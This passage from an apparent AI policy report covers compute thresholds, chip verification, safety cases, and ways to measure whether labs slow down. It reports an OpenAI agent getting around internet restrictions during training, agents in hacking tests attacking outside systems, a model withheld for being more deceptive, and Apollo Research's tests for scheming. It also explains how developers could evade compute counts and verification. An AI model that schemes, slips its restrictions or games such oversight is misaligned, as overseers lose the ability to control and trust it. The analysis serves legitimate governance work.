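Distillation, which means training a model to copy a stronger one, takes even less compute. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then trains a small one on the large model's answers with 5 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's developer must count the compute spent generating private training answers, including discarded ones, but not the compute that trained the large model. The small model could therefore stay below the EU's threshold while keeping much of the large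 model's ability.

A similar gap exists for companies that modify somebody else's model. In the EU, a modifier generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, meaning extra training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. Somebody could therefore remove a downloaded model's safeguards without coming near the threshold.

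The Commission could easily close some of these gaps in the text of the rules, for instance by counting the large model's compute when the same company trains both models. But Erben and colleagues warn that developers have a reason to design around any definition, so officials would have to revise the counting rules often.

### The argument since 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that might be dangerous. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they needed. The filter could be crude because a mistake would usually mean only some extra testing for a company.

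That same year, Sara Hooker, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for this. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The GPT-5 example shows that she was right about the fixed numbers, but this is a smaller problem for a filter than for a cap. A filter that misses some models still brings others in for testing, whereas a cap that misses the dangerous models does not serve its purpose.

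By 2025 the defenders of compute thresholds had changed their advice. Heim co-wrote the study for the Commission, which recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The study argued that 10²⁵ would catch older models that probably posed no systemic risk. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision that would let developers rebut the presumption of risk, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

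In April 2026 the European Commission still had not committed to raising its training compute threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold makes sense if the AI Office can examine only 20 models properly. It makes less sense if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because models need less compute each year to reach any given level. The Commission's power to add models below the threshold helps only if officials learn about them.

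Ansari still considers thresholds a useful first screen but wants rules that apply after training, such as monitoring how customers use models. He assessed 20 such mechanisms and found that 15 already had technical foundations in commercial products, but he judged none adequate against a capable government running its own models.

### Finding the chips

A company can falsify a compute report by understating a run it has declared or by hiding a run completely. To rule out both, a verifier has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

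Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments that don't trust each other could check each other's compliance. They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to registered sites, where they could check a random sample and install cameras. They would also have to find the millions of chips already in use.

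Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to see how many AI chips outsiders can already trace. They could attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to a known owner. Outsiders had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although that search covered only large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. If these were as fast as H100s, about 37,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

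Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. The 1,000-chip site could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in about eleven months. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but owners who deliberately hide their facilities could defeat methods that work on ordinary ones.

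A low cap on training compute is harder to verify than a high one because a violator can exceed it in a smaller building. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, drafters have to lower the cap to keep forbidding that ability. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. A violator could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000, each using about five megawatts, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably.

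### Showing what known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, the owner can show that they aren't being used in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this and give rough 2024 estimates of how long each would take to prepare.

| Method | Access the verifier needs | Main weakness | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the connections between groups of chips | Site visits and cameras, but no code | Blocks some permitted work, such as generating video | Under 1 year |
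| Compare power and network use with a known pattern | Temporary access to code | Needs a new check whenever the work changes | Under 2 years |
| Re-run samples of declared work | Code and model weights, in a data centre both sides trust | Secrets could leak | 1–5 years |
| Attach a tamper-proof monitoring processor to each chip | Physical access to every chip | Needs new hardware that both sides trust | 2–5 years |
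| Have inspectors read the code | Full access to code | Exposes the most valuable secrets | Little new technology needed |

Limiting the connections between groups of chips works because training needs much more communication than ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Once the model is finished, a group of perhaps 128 chips can answer users' questions while sending little more than text to the outside world. If each group has only a slow outside connection, the chips can serve customers but can't efficiently train a large model together. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this check.

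Re-running parts of the training is more precise. The owner keeps records of the training run, including copies of the model saved along the way, and the verifier repeats short segments to see whether the results match. This can confirm almost any fact about the run, but the records contain information that a thief or rival government would want.

The verifier only has to identify enough operations that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run. The 100,000-chip cluster can do 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35 percent of peak. Under a cap of 10²⁶, the owner must account for at least 63 percent of the cluster's work. The share rises to 96 percent under a cap of 10²⁵ and 99.6 percent under a cap of 10²⁴.

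Owners could also exaggerate their legitimate work. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations without repeats might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the owner of the example cluster falsely claimed that a third of its operations were repeats, the claim would hide 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly enough for a 10²⁶ run.

A regulator checking companies in its own country can use less intrusive methods. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and asking cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify large customers and estimate the size of their runs. They note that the AI Act doesn't clearly give the Commission authority to demand such data. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would also flag honest companies with efficient methods, so officials would have to ask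 for a company's training records before accusing it.

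## Requiring a written safety argument

Officials can't tell whether a model is dangerous just from how much compute went into it, but they could require its developer to address that question in a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed.

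Suppose a model scores 47 percent on a biology test. The company reports the score in a system card. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks that the company ran the test its framework required. In a safety case, the company has to explain why a model with that score won't help a novice make a weapon, and a reviewer has to decide whether the explanation is convincing.

### A made-up safety case

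Suppose a company knows that its model, without filters, could help a novice make a biological weapon. It can't argue that the model lacks this ability, so it argues that novices can't access it. Its main claim is that offering the model on its website for the next six months won't give novices serious help with making such a weapon. Three sub-claims support this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
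|---|---|---|
| The filters stop most determined users | Only 20 of 100 hired attackers got past them | Real attackers are no more skilled than the hired ones |
| Staff would catch most of the others in time | Staff blocked 47 of 50 simulated attacks within a day | A novice needs more than a day of help |
| Nobody can steal a copy that has no filters | An outside security team tried to reach the weights and failed | Thieves have no help from an insider |

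An attacker who uses the website has to get past the filters and then escape notice. If the two steps are independent, about 1.2 percent of determined attackers would succeed (0.20 × 0.06). But with only 50 simulated attacks, the share that escapes notice could plausibly be as high as 17 percent, which would raise the result to about 3.3 percent. The company would also have to estimate how many people will try and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

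Setting out the argument like this helps a reviewer decide what to examine most closely. Staff would still catch most attackers if somebody published a reliable way around the filters. But neither the filters nor the staff would help if a thief copied the weights, and the only evidence that the weights are secure is one failed attempt to steal them.

The assumptions in a safety argument need as much scrutiny as the evidence. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify them, and warns that many can't yet be justified. One such assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. They may be able to defend this when the danger comes from human criminals, but it is much harder to defend when the model itself might find a method they missed.

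### A better question with a less certain answer

Under a process obligation, a company can ignore a danger that the procedure doesn't mention, but in a safety case, ignoring it leaves a gap in the argument. For example, a safety case for the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack would have needed a sub-claim that the agents couldn't attack outside systems, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence of it.

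Competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety argument is good enough. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, researchers agreed on only 76 percent of yes-or-no decisions, and judging a whole argument is harder. Redwood Research published a map of the reasoning behind developers' tests of whether a model is aligned with the developer's aims. The researcher who drew it coloured strong steps green, uncertain ones blue and weak ones red. A developer might colour the map differently, but both sides could see which steps they disagreed about.

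Disagreement among reviewers also gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient one. If each of five reviewers had an independent 30 percent chance of accepting an unsound safety case, a company that could ask all five and submit the most favourable answer would get the case approved 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^5). If a regulator assigned one reviewer, the figure would be 30 percent.

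Agreed standards of evidence would reduce the disagreement. OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. In the made-up case, such a standard might set the minimum number of simulated attacks.

### What outsiders can still check

A drafter can surround the judgement with duties that are as easy to verify as a publication deadline.

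| Duty | How to check it | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety case | Ask the regulator for its copy | The regulator has none |
| Finish it before the decision | Compare the filing date with the date of the decision | Training resumes on 1 March and the case arrives on 4 March |
| Supply the evidence it names | Compare the list of evidence with the files | The case cites 50 simulated attacks and the files cover 30 |
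| Get a reviewer's answer | Look for a signed reply on every sub-claim | The reviewer sends one line of approval |

The public can check the date of a safety case that stays secret if the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of it. The hash is a short code calculated from the document, and it would almost certainly change if anybody altered a word. After an accident, a court could use the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't rewritten the argument.

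A bad safety case could pass all four checks, but a reviewer's record over several years would give outsiders more evidence. Suppose one case in ten is unsound. If a reviewer has approved 20 in a row, the chance that all 20 were sound is only about 12 percent (0.9^20). A law could require reviewers to publish how many cases they have approved, rejected and sent back.

### Oil platforms, reactors and AI laws

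Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended the requirement after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. British nuclear site licences also require safety cases, and the nuclear regulator can require an operator to get its consent before restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown.

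These regulators' judgement matters because they can reject a safety case. They also oversee machines that change slowly. An oil operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year.

None of the three American state laws requires a developer to argue that its model is safe enough. The EU Code of Practice comes closest, because a company that signs it must explain in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable. But the company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. Developers have explored the idea voluntarily. Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases in 2024, though it called them preliminary and said that nothing in them was a commitment.

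### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI went further after one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings its own complexity.

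*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the training run.

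Auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the contents of the safety case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. An auditor could check whether OpenAI followed that rule by reading the logs, which OpenAI wants to store so that nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

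All three reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, so they face the same commercial pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thought the industry would be far better off if OpenAI carried out the whole list, but doubted that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

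The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, or from there to customers. It also said that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often the group does so. By then OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor, so its staff can evidently block a release. Stopping a training run halfway may be harder.

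On 30 November, OpenAI's two most senior executives proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would play. Until those questions are settled, each developer would judge its own argument.

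### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research, one of the four organisations with assessors inside OpenAI, makes outside review more precise by testing specific statements instead of asking whether a model is safe. In October, it set out four claims that it thinks every safety case must make about scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers. The claims concern whether training encouraged scheming, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

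In its announcement of the pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives Apollo the same four subjects to assess and describes the work as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. Its terms of access limit what it can see and publish.

One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use. A clean record is harder to interpret because its value depends on how good the company is at detecting attempts. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being willing to work against its developers, and would try once if it were willing. A clean record lowers that chance to about 1.1 percent (0.01/0.91) if the company would detect 90 percent of attempts, but only to about 5.3 percent if it would detect half. Apollo sensibly plans to cover internal use and detection in the same report.

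Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine the training process or verify the developer's claims about it. Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, they would support only part of a safety case for release, because a model with no tendency to deceive could still help a criminal.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to safety cases is that their authors usually want to reach a particular conclusion. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has warned that people who set out to show a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. The best-known example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

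On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". A careful one would have caught the danger.

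Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the people involved assumed the aircraft were safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without properly reading the reports.

The Nimrod case would have passed most of the checks in the table above, since the document existed, it cited evidence and a reviewer had responded to it. It would have failed on timing, because the aircraft had entered service decades earlier. OpenAI's rule has a milder version of this problem when it applies to a run already under way, because the company has by then spent much of the money.

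Independent review is the usual remedy, but QinetiQ, which reviewed the Nimrod safety case, was independent only on paper. A regulator could appoint the reviewer and require a signed finding on each sub-claim, so that a reviewer who hadn't read the evidence would have to sign a false statement. The regulator could also require the developer to state the number of unresolved hazards on the first page, where the Nimrod's would have been very hard to miss.

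Drafters can also require counter-evidence. OpenAI's dissent provides it, and an auditor could check that somebody wrote a dissent and that the training team answered it. The dissent would be more credible if its author didn't report to the person running the training. Redwood Research describes two ways to challenge a test of a model's alignment. Researchers can check whether the model can fool the test, or they can build a fault into a similar model and see whether the test finds it. The second method measures how often the test misses planted faults. If a test caught 18 of 20, its true miss rate for such faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. The Redwood researcher thinks neither method, as developers now use it, strongly supports the developers' conclusions.

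Finally, the developer can state in advance what would make it withdraw the case, as the EU Code already asks of its signatories. A company might choose conditions that will never occur, so the reviewer should be able to add some. In the made-up bioweapon example, the company could repeat the trial with hired attackers every month and promise to switch off all answers about dangerous biology within 24 hours if more than 40 of 100 got past the filters. Reviewers could still dispute the threshold of 40, but an auditor could check whether the company had kept its promise using only the trial results and the time of the switch-off.

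## Turning a promise to slow down into measurable terms

In 2026, many of the people who build frontier models asked for ways to slow down AI progress. Checking whether a company has slowed down is even harder than checking whether it has released a dangerous model, because progress has no agreed unit and most of the evidence about a company's speed stays inside the company.

### The letter and the essay

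On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). By the next day, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

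The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown later, and were not asking for one in July. As an obligation, the request specifies who must act, but not how much they must do, by when, or what evidence would show they had done it. The government could therefore meet it by doing very little, such as paying for a workshop.

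On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In the documents for its stock market listing, the company told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

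According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main obstacle, which is that a company slowing down alone would lose customers and staff while its rivals built the dangerous models anyway. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but it is also why a measure of pace would be valuable. Each developer might agree to slow down if it could see that the others had done so.

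### Six possible measures

| Measure | What it shows | Who holds the data | How to meet a limit and still speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, per run or per year | How much computing the company spends | The company, though outsiders can estimate its chips | Get more ability from each operation |
| Notice before large training runs | How many large runs are coming, and when | The authority that receives the notices | Give notice of every run and start runs more often |
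| Time between releases | How often the public gets a new model | Everybody | Train new models and use them only internally |
| Capability scores | How well models do on a set of tests | Everybody for released models, the company for the rest | Improve skills that the tests leave out |
| Share of research led by AI | How far the company has automated its work | The company | Have staff sign off on the AI's plans, so that the work counts as human-led |
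| Log-perplexity | How well a model predicts text before the later stages of training | The company | Improve the model in those later stages |

### Compute, notices and release dates

The best evidence on whether these measures would work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR used internal test scores, data on training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

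METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If Anthropic had promised in October 2025 to let its training compute grow no faster than before, it could have kept that promise while its models improved nearly twice as fast. A freeze on compute would have been stricter, but developers would still have gained as the compute needed to reach a given capability fell.

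Requiring notice doesn't slow companies down, but it could help outsiders count training runs. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Under a notice rule, officials would have known about each of those runs that was large enough to be covered. A stricter rule could require six months between large runs. A company could get around that by training one model continuously and giving its staff a new version every month, so drafters would have to count each version that enters internal use.

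Release dates are the easiest of the six measures to check and probably the worst measure of pace. In 2026, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after US officials assessed its capabilities (Fortune, 2026). A delay like this keeps a model from customers, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every three months but promises to release only one a year. Just before each release, its staff would be using a model three generations ahead of the public's. Outsiders would know less about the frontier than they did before the promise. Mowshowitz makes a related point about METR's data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data rule out the argument that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos, only when they include Anthropic's internal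 models as well as its public ones.

### Capability scores

Test scores measure what models can do, which is closer to what the letter's signatories worry about. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in March 2026, an increase of about 15 points a year.

If developers promised to halve that rate, the best score should rise by about 3.7 points in six months instead of 7.4. But each model's score on the index is uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, runs from 153.7 to 159.65, which is wider than the 3.7-point difference inspectors would be looking for. They might need a year or more to tell whether developers had kept the promise.

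Anthropic has already had trouble of this kind with one of its own thresholds. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

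In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But they thought it plausible, looking at much the same data as Anthropic, that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A duty that began when progress had "doubled" would cause the same dispute every time, because the uncertainty is larger than the distance to the threshold. Drafters could instead make the duty begin when the company can no longer rule out a doubling. That duty would have applied with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. OpenAI used the same logic when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. However, some companies would have to slow down too early.

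### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how Claude judges Claude's work. Outsiders could check it by rating a random sample of tasks themselves. With 400 tasks, their estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large error in either direction.

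OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. It reported that its researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder tasks. But it warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

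METR's findings support that warning. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for experiments to run.

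A cap on AI-led research would also miss much of what speeds research up. Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. A company could therefore keep the AI-led share at 26 percent for years while its human-led projects kept getting faster.

### Perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track how well their models predict text and use the result to set common limits.

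A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Testers then measure how well the base model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is called the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction.

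If the model gave the correct token probabilities of 50, 25 and 40 percent in three cases, the negative natural logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average, the log-perplexity, would be 1.0. The typical probability for the correct token would then be *e*^(−1.0), or about 37 percent.

OpenAI measured its base models on code from its own internal codebase that it had kept out of training.

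| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that OpenAI can't predict |

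Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out the score of an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text.

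Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't measure much of the progress in AI. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still built its first reasoning models.

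Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's system splits a file into 250 tokens and its model averages 0.80 per token, while a rival's splits it into 200 tokens and its model averages 1.00. Both models total 200, so they predict the file equally well, but the first seems much better. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file instead of tokens. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and with OpenAI's permission it tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

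### From a measure to a limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. One possible condition is developing a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has proposed no number or date for the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Microsoft has promised to share its scores, a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit. Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named one.

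A drafter could fill in the missing parts with a clause like this one, whose numbers are again made up:

> No company may use a base model that scores below 0.70 until the national AI institute confirms that the company's monitors catch at least 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. Evaluators working inside the company must test every large base model within a week of the end of pretraining, on text that the institute keeps secret. They must publish whether the model scored above or below 0.70, but not the score itself.

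A developer whose model scores 0.76 would fall to the 0.70 limit in less than five months at the pace since February 2026, but would take almost three years at the earlier pace. The institute would first have to test known models on its own text to find the equivalent limit, because a score of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't mean the same thing on other text.

If a company knew that the institute tested only code, it could score badly on purpose by leaving code out of its training data. The institute could prevent this by testing on many kinds of text. It's harder to stop a company from making a permitted base model far more capable through later training. The clause would therefore need a second limit based on capability tests of the finished model, including versions that only the company's staff use.

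The evaluators would need access like METR's at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors who work inside companies could eventually check pacing commitments. But METR's study shows how little the public might learn from such assessors, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

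His concern is reasonable, but it applies much less to a limit. To show that a company is keeping to a limit, evaluators only have to publish whether the model is above or below it, and can keep their methods and the exact score private. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluators, so it would help if the same team tested every company with the same text.

Governments that don't trust each other would find this much harder. Inspectors would need to run a rival country's base model to test it, and few governments would give them access to the weights. An agreement between states would probably have to start with chips and training compute, which inspectors can check with less access to secrets.
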